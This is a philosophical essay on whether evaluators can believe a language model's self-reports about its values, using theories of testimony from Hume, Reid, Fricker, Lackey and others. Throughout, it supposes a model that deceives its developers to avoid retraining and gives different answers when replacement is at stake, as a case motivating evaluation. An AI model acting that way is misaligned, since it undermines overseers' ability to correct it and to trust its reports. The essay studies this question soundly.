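# Should We Take an AI System's Word About Its Own Values? Reductionist and Anti-Reductionist Theories of Testimony

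## What do the two theories of testimony say?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing. Reading a newspaper, hearing a doctor's diagnosis and following a stranger's directions all count, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) points out, and most of what anyone knows about history or geography came from testimony. Philosophers ask when a hearer may believe what a speaker says, and why. Two answers go back to eighteenth-century Scotland. David Hume held that people trust testimony because they have seen that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid held that people trust testimony by nature, before experience, and that experience only limits this trust. Hume's position is now called reductionism and Reid's anti-reductionism, names that come from work C. A. J. Coady published in 1973, according to the Internet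 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*.

Artificial intelligence is a new case for this old dispute. Suppose an evaluator, whose job is to test AI systems, asks a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) whether it would deceive its developers to avoid retraining. The model answers that it would not, because it values honesty. This answer is a self-report, a statement an AI system makes about itself, and the evaluator wants to know whether it is true but has no easy way to check. May the evaluator believe it, and if so, on what basis?

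### The two principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with two everyday cases. In the first, a friend tells you that your team won last night. You know she is a highly reliable sports reporter and have no reason to doubt her, so you believe her. Your belief is clearly justified, meaning that you hold it on a good enough basis. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing. You have no reason to doubt him, but you don't know whether he often tells the truth. It is much less clear whether you are justified in believing him, and reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about it.

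Reductionists accept a principle called Positive Reasons. It has the form of a definition. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if, and only if,

- (a) the hearer has positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony; and
- (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater, that is, no standing reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true.

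Anti-reductionists reject clause (a). Their principle, Presumptive Right, is that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if clause (b) holds. Both sides accept that hearers should not believe everything they are told, but they disagree about whether the absence of grounds for doubt is enough to justify belief.

The theories are named for their views on where this justification comes from. Reductionists say it reduces to perception, memory and inference. On their view, we hear the friend speak, remember that such reports have turned out true, and infer that this one probably is too. Anti-reductionists say testimony is itself a basic source of justification, alongside those three.

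A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If a passer-by tells you that there is a petrol station around the corner, your memory of hearing that it closed this year is a defeater. Further evidence can defeat a defeater, which is why both principles include the word "undefeated". If someone else tells you that the station has reopened, you may go back to believing the passer-by. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy, such as catching your guide winking at a companion, from conditions that only cancel the right to presume that the speaker is trustworthy. If you learn that your guide arrived in town an hour ago, you have no evidence that the directions are wrong, but you can no longer presume that they are right. A default right to believe speakers is much weaker if any open question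 about the speaker can defeat it than if only signs of deceit can, and anti-reductionists differ over which they mean.

Anti-reductionists grant the hearer a default entitlement, a right to believe that needs no supporting argument from the hearer and is lost only when there is a reason against believing. An older entry under the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a computer that saves a document to the current drive unless the user names another. Tyler Burge, an anti-reductionist, keeps the word "justification" for hearers who are aware of their entitlement. On his usage, a small child can be entitled to believe her father without being able to say why.

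### Global and local reductionism

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons must show. Suppose a friend tells you that he got a puppy. A global reductionist says you need evidence that testimony in general is reliable. A local reductionist says you need evidence that this friend is reliable on this subject and on this occasion. For example, you might know that he usually tells the truth about pets because you have visited and seen the ones he told you about before.

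Even if somebody established that most assertions are true, the evaluator would learn very little about whether to believe a language model's prediction of its own conduct. Fricker makes the same point about people. She argues that the generalization is not enough to justify trusting a particular utterance, because the circumstances can make that utterance doubtful even if most utterances are true. Nor is the generalization necessary, since a hearer can have good grounds for trusting one speaker on one matter without any view about assertions in general. For example, a man who is notoriously wrong about many things can still be right about whether he has a headache.

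Fricker also specifies what the local evidence has to establish. A speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if and only if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Either condition can fail without the other. A model might misreport its values because it was trained to give pleasing answers, or because nothing in it tracks how it would behave under pressure. An evaluator who rules out deceit therefore still has to establish competence. Whether "sincere" applies to a model at all is a separate problem.

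Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that Hume's hearers rely on what experience has taught them about human nature: people generally incline to truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Critics often read Hume as relying instead on a tally of past hits and misses. On Faulkner's reading, hearers use their knowledge of human nature to judge what sort of speaker they face, and they grow warier if the speaker has a doubtful character, has an interest in the matter, or protests too much. Fricker also thinks that a theory of the speaker's psychology is better evidence than extrapolation from past accuracy alone, and should override it where they conflict. If they are right, extending the account to AI is harder than it would be if a tally were enough, because an evaluator can't assume that what experience teaches about people also holds for a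 speaker with a different history and no obvious capacity for shame.

### Objections to reductionism

Coady's best-known objection is that the global reductionist's evidence is circular. You want to check something Alice told you, so you ask Bill. That helps only if Bill is reliable, so you ask Carly about Bill. Eventually you either come back to Alice or need another witness, whose reliability you must also check. Coady pointed out that in several places where Hume describes the experience that supports trust in testimony, Hume himself relies on what other people observed and reported.

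A related complaint is that no one has made enough first-hand checks. Few people have seen a birth, tested a law of physics or surveyed a coastline, yet global reductionists seem to need confirmation across all these fields. James Van Cleve, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia reports, thinks this worry is overblown. He has seen for himself that the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal exist, and has confirmed thousands of everyday reports about where to find the beer or the restroom. He says the proportion of checks that came out well is what matters, even if they cover only a small share of his beliefs. Tomoji Shogenji adds that much of the checking is unintentional. People's expectations rest partly on what others have told them, so each expectation that comes true slightly supports the credibility of testimony.

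Van Cleve's reply has some force, but it relies on sampling, and a small sample is informative only if it resembles the rest. Jennifer Lackey objects that testimony is too varied for that. People who report on events in Greece 2,500 years ago have little in common with people who report on the furniture next door. Finding the beer in the fridge supports other reports about everyday things, but not much else. The same limit applies to models, probably more sharply. Thousands of confirmed answers about chemistry are a good sample of a model's answers about chemistry, but not of its answers about its own values.

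Fricker's response to the circle is to concede it and deny that it matters. She agrees that the prospects for a global reduction look hopeless, because every child acquires a language and a picture of the world by simply trusting what others say. But the anti-reductionist needs more than this concession. The argument Fricker has in her sights runs as follows:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
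2. In general, a hearer cannot confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So testimony yields knowledge only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust.
4. So they have such a right.

The circle shows that nobody can confirm all testimony at once. Premise 2 is only about confirming one speaker on one occasion, which Fricker thinks hearers do all the time. They may use knowledge they got from other people, as long as they don't rely on the word of the speaker they are checking. An evaluator could meet this standard by using colleagues' experiments on the model, but not the model's assurance that its earlier assurances were true.

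Young children are a problem for both local and global reductionists. A five-year-old whose father tells her that Australia fills a whole continent seems to learn something, even though she has never checked his statements about geography. Reid argued similarly that trust does not come from experience, because it would then grow with experience, and it is in fact strongest in childhood. Van Cleve concedes that small children's trust is justified only in a practical sense. In later work, Fricker exempts children from the reductionist requirement while they are still developing, but holds adults to it.

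Lackey argues in *On Testimony*, an interview with Richard Marshall, that the objection applies equally to anti-reductionism. Anti-reductionists require that the hearer have no defeaters, or reasons for doubt, and this condition is worth something only if the hearer is capable of having them. But a child too young to have reasons for trusting a speaker is also too young to have reasons for distrusting one. If Lackey is right, the case of children favours neither side. In any event, it has little bearing on the evaluator, who is an adult with time and test equipment.

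Critics of local reductionism object that we can justifiably believe strangers we know almost nothing about. If you ask the first person you see in a foreign country for your hotel, you may believe them when they say it is three blocks down the road. Tim Kenyon and others reply that you know more than you think. The older Stanford entry notes that a traveller can usually tell whether someone is local, simple directions are easy to get right, and a passer-by has little motive to lie. A reductionist can count these background facts about the practice of telling people things as positive reasons. The entry also confines its core cases to easily known matters where the speaker has little reason to deceive, and says that a self-serving assertion gives a hearer special reason for doubt. The model's statement that it values honesty is very different from street directions in this respect, because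 a model that did want to avoid retraining would have every reason to say it.

Fricker also allows hearers some defaults with strangers, but of a different sort from the anti-reductionist's. She says hearers must always assess the speaker, if only by staying alert. Within that assessment, they may assume the speaker is sincere until they notice signs otherwise. They may also assume competence on a range of everyday subjects, such as what is in front of the speaker, what they had for breakfast, and their name, workplace and tastes. Fricker bases these defaults on a fact about people, that normal people are nearly always right about such things, and she allows no default on subjects where people often go wrong. "I value honesty" may therefore not qualify, even though it resembles her examples.

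Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research on lie detection that the alertness Fricker recommends, monitoring speakers for signs of deceit, is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Other writers dispute this on empirical grounds. If Michaelian is right, a local reductionist can't get positive reasons from a speaker's face or tone of voice and would need a more reliable source, such as a checked record. A language model's typed answer comes with no face or tone of voice to read.

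### The charge of gullibility

Anti-reductionists avoid all of these difficulties by dropping clause (a), but their critics say that the resulting view is too credulous. If you come across a post by an anonymous blogger on some arbitrary website and have no reason to doubt it, Presumptive Right allows you to believe it, which strikes most people as careless. Fricker calls the principle "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that if a significant percentage of Fs are not G, one should not conclude that something is G merely because it is an F. False assertions are quite common, whether through lying or honest error, especially on some subjects, so one should not conclude that an assertion is true merely because somebody made it.

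Lackey's example isolates the point better, since a reader of blogs knows something about bloggers. A walker sees an alien drop a book that looks like a diary in English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. The report happens to be true and reliable. But the walker has no idea whether aliens value truthfulness, whether their "diaries" are what people on Earth would call science fiction, or whether the book is in English rather than a lookalike language in which the sign for "not" affirms. She has no defeater, but she also has no positive reason to believe what she reads, and Lackey thinks it would be plainly irrational for her to believe it.

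Some anti-reductionists report the opposite intuition, that the walker may believe the diary until something counts against it. Christopher Green compares the case to perception. Someone wakes in unfamiliar surroundings and seems to see objects through a window, but has no evidence that it is a window rather than a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green suggests that if this person may trust their eyes, the walker may trust the diary. He also points to the law of fraud. A plaintiff who had good reason to doubt a fraudster's statement cannot recover damages, but one who only lacked evidence of the fraudster's honesty can. This shows that a rule without clause (a) is workable. It shows less about belief, because courts in fraud cases are also deciding who should bear the loss from a lie, and it would be odd to let the liar off because the victim was trusting.

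Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson try to meet the charge by requiring the hearer to be sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness, though not to have positive reasons for trust. Fricker thinks that a right to believe a speaker without assessing them is hardly presumptive if it comes with a duty to keep watching them. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may now be largely about who gets to use the label "anti-reductionist". That seems fair, and the practical gap between the camps is narrower too, since an evaluator who follows Goldberg and Henderson still has to look for signs of untrustworthiness before relying on the model's answer.

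Of these cases, the diary is the closest to the evaluator's, because in both the words are familiar but the habits that normally lie behind them in a human speaker may be missing. But evaluators know a lot about how developers build models, and they can ask the same question many times in different settings, while the walker cannot question the diary.

### Speaker and hearer together

In *It Takes Two to Tango* and later work, Lackey defends a hybrid view, on which both the speaker and the hearer have to contribute something. She does not conclude from the diary that the reductionists are right, and she argues against them with another example. A has excellent reasons to regard B as a reliable source, and B tells A that C is highly trustworthy, particularly about wild birds. C then tells A that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. This is true, but B has made a rare mistake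 about C, who is incompetent and insincere and came to the belief by wishful thinking. Although A has done everything one could ask of a hearer, Lackey argues that A's belief is not justified, because C's testimony was not reliable.

On the hybrid view, the speaker's testimony must be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reasons for accepting it. Because justification also depends on the speaker's reliability, these reasons can be weaker than a reductionist would want. They only need to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. Lackey finds them in the context (an astronomy lecture versus an astrology lecture), the kind of report (the time of day versus the achievements of the speaker's children), and the kind of speaker (an accountant on taxes versus a politician on an opponent's character). Critics reply that at least some hybrid views face the old objections or new ones,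 and the debate is unsettled.

The example of the birds shows why an evaluator should be wary of second-hand confidence. A developer with an excellent reputation may vouch for a model in good faith, and the evaluator may be reasonable to listen, even though the model's reports about itself are unreliable. Having more reasons to trust those reports would not make them reliable. The evaluator can, however, look for evidence that would probably have come out differently if the model were unreliable.

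### From human speakers to language models

A language model comes to say that it values honesty through its training. Developers start with a neural network, a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. They train it on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, adjusting the numbers after each prediction to make the next one slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a liar's. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers and reinforce the outputs that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This stage gives the model its assistant manner and its usual answers about itself, quite possibly including the one the evaluator heard. The "values" of such a system are the stable dispositions that determine what it does when aims conflict, for instance when honesty would lead to retraining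 and a lie would prevent it. This definition doesn't assume that the system is conscious. It also doesn't require taking a side in the debate that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. The evaluator needs to know whether the model has the disposition it reports, and whether its report is a good guide to that disposition.

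Post-training could produce both the report and the disposition, or only the report, since a sentence about honesty is much easier to score than honest conduct in a situation that no grader has set up. This is why it isn't enough to ask which theory of testimony is correct. Even convinced anti-reductionists think the right to believe people has a basis, though they disagree about what it is. Reid based it on a natural tendency to speak the truth, matched by a natural tendency to believe. Burge bases it on the hearer having received an intelligible message. Many philosophers would add that people have special authority when they talk about their own minds. Others look to the responsibility a speaker takes on by telling someone something, which raises a doubt about machines. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the artifacts of testimonial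 practice but not the standing of a testifier.

Each of these grounds may apply to a language model fully, partly or not at all, and each can be examined separately. It would be a mistake to dismiss in advance everything a model says about itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects to relying on AI testimony in other domains while dismissing it wholesale when it concerns inner states. The paper does not call for high confidence in such reports, only for evaluating them by the same procedures that hearers apply to other testimony. If some ground for default trust does apply to the model, the evaluator may start by believing it but must then look for defeaters. If none does, the evaluator is in the position that the local reductionist ascribes to all hearers, and needs evidence, independent of the model's own word, that this model is reliable about its values.

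## Can an AI system testify, or is its output an instrument reading?

Anti-reductionists hold that we are entitled by default to believe testimony, but they don't extend this entitlement to instrument readings. When you read 26 degrees off a thermometer, most philosophers say you need some reason to think it works, even if only that it has worked before. So the evaluator first has to settle whether an AI system's statement "I value honesty" is testimony or a kind of instrument reading. If it is an instrument reading, the evaluator needs evidence of its reliability, regardless of whether Reid or Hume was right about human testimony. If it is testimony, a default right to believe it is at least possible.

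*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) summarizes Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, which sets two conditions for trusting one. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. Users have such a basis if they have repeatedly seen the instrument give good results, or if other people have told them it is a good way to find out the time or the temperature. Local reductionists require something similar of someone listening to a speaker. Sosa thinks human testimony also depends on an instrument, because we use language to reach other people's minds and he counts language as an instrument. Most writers distinguish testimony from instrument readings more sharply, by asking what a testifier has to be.

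### What makes someone a testifier

Some accounts of testimony require the speaker to believe what she says, because they treat testimony as passing on what she already knows. Others require her to intend to inform the hearer. Sanford Goldberg requires her to be responsible, meaning that others can assess her as a rational agent and blame her if she is wrong. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, adds that many philosophers want a speaker whom the hearer can trust in the full sense, so that a failure would betray him rather than just disappoint him the way a car does when it won't start.

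Jennifer Lackey's definition looks at first as if it would let machines in. As Freiman reports it, a speaker testifies that p by an act of communication if and only if, partly because of the act's content, either

- (1) the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information that p, or
- (2) people reasonably take the act as conveying that information.

Clause (2) covers cases such as Sylvia Plath's diaries, which inform readers Plath may never have meant to address. A model's answer often satisfies clause (2) too. But Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires, goals and motives, so a model is the wrong sort of thing to be the speaker.

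Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements when there is no such person. Yet she grants that a passenger who learns that the voice is automatic has as good a basis as before for believing it. If so, denying that an output is testimony settles very little about whether to believe it. The passenger's basis is presumably that the railway has every reason to keep the announcements accurate, and that trains do turn up where the voice sends people. A model's developer may have just as much reason to want the model's self-reports to be accurate, but has far fewer chances to check them.

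Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that language models can't be cooperative speakers. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, which is a way of respecting them, and we ought to respect those who respect us. But we don't owe language models this respect. The argument depends on that last premise, and anyone who thought a model did care about getting things right for its users would reject it first.

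### Three attempts to let machines in

Billy Wheeler proposes a different test, which Iizuka describes. A source counts as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, which a thermometer can't do. Iizuka doubted that the ChatGPT of 2023 had this ability, but that judgment should be rechecked for later systems. Oddly, the possible ability to deceive that worries an evaluator would, if the model has it, qualify the model as a testifier. Wheeler combines the test with a reliabilist theory, on which a machine's testimony justifies belief only if the machine is reliable, so he doesn't treat passing the test as a reason for trust.

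Christopher Green bases his argument on the hearer. Suppose you read that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president of the United States, and believe it. Your epistemic state, the content of your belief, the abilities you use and your experience may all be the same whether a friend or ChatGPT wrote the sentence. Green concludes that the machine's output is then testimony too. This is a good argument about what happens in the hearer, but it doesn't show that the hearer has the same right to believe in both cases. In Lackey's albatross example, the hearer had also done everything one could ask, but Lackey still thought the belief unjustified because of a problem with the speaker.

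*The Inconsistency Critique* bases its charge of double standards on the distinction between an informant, whom we can challenge and hold to standards, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. Edward Craig drew this distinction and Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth) developed it. People argue with chatbots, accept "you're right, I was mistaken" as a retraction, and get annoyed at evasive answers, which suggests that on most subjects they already treat chatbots as informants.

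An evaluator can escape this charge fairly easily. The paper allows researchers and developers to treat outputs as data to check, as long as they do so for every subject. It also mainly targets dismissals of reports about feeling and consciousness. Statements about preferences and policies come nearest to statements about values, and the paper treats them as a separate class. It notes that people often read them as descriptions of how the developers configured the system. Read that way, "I value honesty" is a claim about a product, and an evaluator can test it without deciding whether anyone is speaking.

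### A third category

Other philosophers would add a new category instead of extending an old one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, treat chatbots as "proto-assertors", a status somewhere between making assertions and not making them. Freiman thinks the problem is the theory of testimony, which philosophers built around humans. He agrees that machines have no intentions, that we cannot hold them responsible and that trust in the full sense does not apply to them. But he doesn't conclude that they are instruments, because the theory of instruments deals with needles and warning lights and explains little about sources that produce sentences.

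He proposes the concept of "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge that p from a conversational AI in this way if

- (i) the AI produces an output that states p, or from which one can infer p;
- (ii) an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
- (iii) receiving the output is, for the person, similar to receiving testimony that p from a human; and
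- (iv) p is true.

A chatbot that composes its own answer about vaccination figures satisfies clause (ii), but the recorded voice on a defibrillator does not, because a person composed its words in advance.

This is too generous as an account of knowledge. None of the four clauses requires the AI to be reliable, or the hearer to have any reason to believe it. On this account, an evaluator would gain knowledge from a model that produced "I value honesty" at random and happened to be right.

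Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, finds the definition too narrow in another respect. A student asks several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of the results. Her professor sees that a model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student picked the text, a human was arguably directly involved, so the case may not count as AI-testimony. Bell's larger complaint is that we can't tell from a new concept when to rely on the outputs it covers. Freiman could reply that the concept gives researchers something definite to study. Bell grants this, but researchers would still have to do the study.

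### Taking the answer at face value, or not

Iizuka asks how the hearer takes a machine's output, rather than what the machine is. A hearer who regards a source as a testifier takes its output at face value, and believes p when the output is p. One who regards it as an instrument uses the output to form a belief that may be quite different. People can take either attitude to a human or to a machine. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, so when it shows 1:55, he concludes that it is 1:45. He also imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and calls the clear sky yellow. A researcher who has studied this man for some time can hear him say "yellow" and learn that the sky is blue.

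On this view, an instrument must be stable, by which Iizuka means that its output stands in a constant relation to the way the world is. A clock that is always ten minutes ahead is stable, but one that is sometimes five minutes behind and sometimes four hours ahead isn't. The user must also properly believe that the instrument is stable and have a reliable way of getting from its output to a belief.

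Treating an AI system's output as an instrument reading gives the evaluator options besides believing or dismissing it. Suppose that models which answer "I would never deceive you" turn out in tests to deceive more often than models which answer "I don't think I would, but I can't be sure". The evaluator could then learn something from the confident answer without believing it. But this works only if a model's answers vary with its values. If a model would say "I value honesty" whatever its values were, that answer would be no evidence of what they are. Post-training also shapes what a model says about itself, so its self-reports may be quite good instruments for finding out what its developers wanted it to say.

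AI systems are better suited than people to being treated as instruments. As Iizuka points out, it would be rude to ask a person the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, and it is disrespectful to listen to someone without expecting the truth and draw your own conclusions. Neither concern applies much to current AI systems. Many people also use the same system and can share what they learn about its quirks. For instance, philosophers who translate with ChatGPT learn that it often translates their technical term "defeat" as the Japanese word for losing, and they put in the right word themselves.

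They can do this because they know the right word. An evaluator could correct a model's self-reports in the same way only after learning some models' values by some other means.

### Treating a model as if it were a testifier

Bell would keep the concept of testimony unchanged and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier wherever this helps to answer a question, without claiming that it is one. To judge when the analogy holds, Bell adapts Mary Hesse's account of good analogies in science. Human testifiers and AI systems have some similar observable properties, and in humans these cause or ground a further property that interests us. If no known difference between humans and AI systems would break that connection, it is reasonable to think that the AI systems have the further property too.

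To choose between two human experts in a field you know nothing about, you would look at whether other experts agree with them, at their past records and at signs of bias. Each of these has a close counterpart in AI systems, and a record of accuracy is the same thing in both, so the advice applies to AI systems too. Bell finds the same pattern in Amber Ross's argument about opaque systems, whose workings nobody can explain. Ross argues that we rightly defer to human experts whose reasoning we can't follow, so we may defer to an opaque AI under similar conditions.

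By Bell's own account, the method is poorly suited to questions about a system's internal makeup. On the question of what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief, Bell says that humans are probably not similar enough to language models for the comparison to help much. The significant differences Bell lists include belief, sincerity, personal relationships and post-training. Philosophers appeal to most of these to explain why we may trust people by default. So the analogy supports judging a model's self-reports by their track record, as we would judge an expert's forecasts, but it gives little support to believing them before they have one.

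### Who answers for a false self-report?

On the accounts so far, testimony is mainly a way of getting information. Defenders of the assurance view, including Richard Moran, Paul Faulkner and Hinchman (2005, *Telling as Inviting to Trust*), think that this misses what happens when one person tells another something. In Hinchman's example, a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe it, he slights her. He wouldn't necessarily slight her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he doubted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. Hinchman explains the difference by saying that to tell someone something is to invite their trust, and that the man in the first case has turned the invitation down.

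A speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if he recognizes that, in asserting p, she intends him to gain a prima facie entitlement to believe p simply by recognizing this intention. The entitlement is prima facie because other reasons can still defeat it. It comes from understanding what she is doing, not from evidence that she is reliable. In exchange, she becomes answerable to him. If someone challenges his belief, he can go back to her for a reason, and if she can't give one, she has misled him and not merely said something unfounded in his presence.

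This would be a convenient basis for trusting an AI system because it doesn't require a track record, but it does require a speaker with the right intention and someone the hearer can go back to. An evaluator can ask the model to justify its answer and will get a fluent reply, but producing more text isn't obviously the same as taking responsibility for the earlier text. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that it can't be. Following Robert Brandom, it holds that asserting something is an action and that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons. On this view, anyone who thinks machines can't be responsible for what they do should also think they can't be accountable for the quality of their outputs.

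A common response is that people or companies are responsible for what the machine says. Philip Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion, and places any ultimate responsibility with persons or companies. Löhr objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that this works only some of the time. He imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. If it tells you that the sun is shining and you walk out into the rain, Amazon will correctly point out that it sold you a learning system and learning systems make mistakes. You have a complaint against the company only if the device is defective. By contrast, when a person tells you something, she is responsible to you in particular for its truth, and Löhr thinks a company's legal liability is the wrong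 kind of thing to replace that responsibility. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that they don't really say anything, and he prefers to extend it.

His argument is weaker for values than for the weather. A developer doesn't control whether an assistant gets this afternoon's weather right, but it did train the model's dispositions and its answers about them. "This model will not deceive you" is close to a product description, and it seems reasonable to hold a company to its product descriptions. But then the company gives the assurance and the model relays it, so the evaluator should ask whether the company knows it to be true. Often it won't, which is a good reason to have an evaluator. Liability may make a developer more careful, which is some evidence for the statement, but care helps little when the developer can't observe whether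 the statement is true. It is also hard to say who should be careful. Freiman invokes what Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one is clearly responsible for it, and he leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

Correcting a model afterwards may not be a substitute for blaming it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They think that models fine-tuned for correctness, meaning trained further to give more correct answers, may meet the first requirement but fail the second. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they explain that people can mark a model's outputs down and feed the marks back to it, but this isn't bad for the model, because it has no interests.

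The evaluator's case partly challenges this. If the model would deceive its developers to avoid retraining, the threat of retraining may affect its conduct much as the threat of a penalty affects a person's, whether or not the model has interests. But that threat wouldn't make its self-reports more trustworthy, because penalties for false statements encourage true ones only if somebody can tell which statements are false. Where nobody can, developers will tend to correct the answers that worry them, and "I might deceive you" would worry them even if it were true. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* makes a similar point about testimony in general. Human testimonial practice influences a model's output, but the model's descent from that practice supports the output only if correction that is sensitive to the subject in question survives selection and training.

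### Does a model present anything as believed?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is not even a candidate for the kind of trust we give to people. He distinguishes this from the trust we give to objects such as parachutes. Both involve reliance, but you can rely on a person without trusting him. A slapdash tax adviser may do a good job on your return because his boss regularly audits his work. Trusting someone as an informant takes more than that, and Pritchard's argument needs only one modest condition:

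1. An informant is worthy of interpersonal trust only if she presents information that she believes to be true.
2. Generative AI does not understand the information it presents.
3. Something that does not understand a claim cannot believe it.
4. So generative AI is not the kind of thing that could be worthy of interpersonal trust.

Pritchard supports premise 1 with one of Lackey's cases. A creationist teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on discovering that she had never believed them. A liar also fails the condition, although he is capable of telling people what he believes. Pritchard thinks generative AI lacks this capacity, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He attributes our tendency to trust it anyway to the ELIZA effect, the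 habit of reading human thought into humanlike output. He argues separately that it fails even as an object of trust, because a generally reliable source could still easily go wrong.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Pritchard defends quite briefly. He says that generative AI learned to mimic human thought from massive amounts of human material, and that an effective mimic isn't thereby a thinker. Both points are true, but they don't show that what started as mimicry has to stay mimicry, any more than it does for a child who learns to talk by copying adults. For a fuller defence he refers readers to work published between 2019 and 2025, which deals with earlier systems, and he acknowledges some dissent. He also leaves open that agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, might qualify. Such agents are now in wide use, but he doubts that they qualify because developers build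 them by extending generative AI. Bell also presumes that current systems lack genuine mental states, but treats this as a reasonable assumption that could change, and cites philosophers who are optimistic even about present-day AI.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply more directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Developers fine-tune chatbots for factual accuracy, among other things. Internal states that help a model give true answers persist through this training because they carry information about the world. The success of those states depends on how the world is, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this dependence helps make the states refer to the world. A system whose internal states refer to things need not have beliefs about them, but it is much more than a mimic.

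The reply works less well for statements about values. A grader can mark an answer about the boiling point of water right or wrong, but "I would not deceive you" is much harder to mark, so this training may do little to preserve internal states that carry information about whether the model would deceive. A model might therefore believe, in some reasonable sense, that water boils at 100 degrees at sea level, yet describe its own values without having any belief about them. If believing something largely means being disposed to reason and act accordingly, experiments could help decide whether a model has beliefs about its values. They would test whether its description of its values fits its predictions of what it would do in particular cases, and whether both fit what it then does.

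If they don't fit, the creationist teacher is a better comparison than the thermometer. She teaches evolution because her job requires it, and a model may produce "I value honesty" because post-training rewards that answer. Her pupils can still reasonably rely on her, because biologists worked out the theory and had evidence for it. But the developer supplied the model's account of its values, quite possibly before anyone knew whether this model would live up to it.

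### What follows for self-reports

If a model counts as a testifier, reductionists will still ask for evidence, and anti-reductionists may extend the default entitlement to it only if whatever supports that entitlement in people is also present in the model. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, treats language models as ordinary testifiers and concludes that a model's word alone doesn't justify belief under reductionism, anti-reductionism or a hybrid view, although a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions.

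If an AI system's output is an instrument reading, the debate over whether to trust testimony by default doesn't apply. The evaluator has to calibrate the instrument by comparing self-reports with values established in another way. The evaluator still has to worry about sincerity, because a model, unlike a thermometer, might give a different reading when someone is about to decide whether to replace it. A calibration carried out when nothing was at stake might then fail in the cases where the evaluator most needs it. Wheeler's question of whether the system can deceive or withhold depending on the situation therefore matters just as much to someone who refuses to call the system a testifier.

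If AI output is neither testimony nor an instrument reading, no existing theory provides a default right to believe it. Someone could develop a new theory that does, but they would have to explain what justifies that right. Until then, an evaluator needs much the same evidence as for an instrument.

Classifying a model's output as testimony changes what an evaluator may do only if that classification is correct and anti-reductionism is true. Even then, models lack the natural truthfulness that Reid relied on, though developers can train them to be honest.

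## Does training do for AI what nature does for human honesty?

In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), part of which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints, Reid says that truth-telling "requires no art or training" and that people do it naturally unless something holds them back. A language model has no such instinct, so any honesty it has came from training. A trained habit might still serve the same purpose as a natural one, but that depends on what purpose natural honesty serves in Reid's account.

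### Reid's two principles

Reid begins by asking why we rely on people to keep using words for the same things. Experience shows us only how they have used words in the past, and they are free to use them differently tomorrow. They haven't promised not to, and a promise wouldn't help, because we would first have to trust the words it was made in. Nobody with common sense, Reid remarks, "ever thought of taking a man's own word for his honesty". An evaluator who asks a model whether its answers about its values are honest runs into the same problem.

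Reid's solution is that God gave people two matching principles. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what we really think. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others tell us. Veracity operates even in the greatest liars, who Reid estimates tell a hundred truths for every lie. He compares lying to taking medicine, which people do only for some further purpose. He thinks truth-telling is instinctive because children tell the truth before they can understand moral or prudent reasons for it, and because he finds no motive behind his own everyday truth-telling when he watches himself closely.

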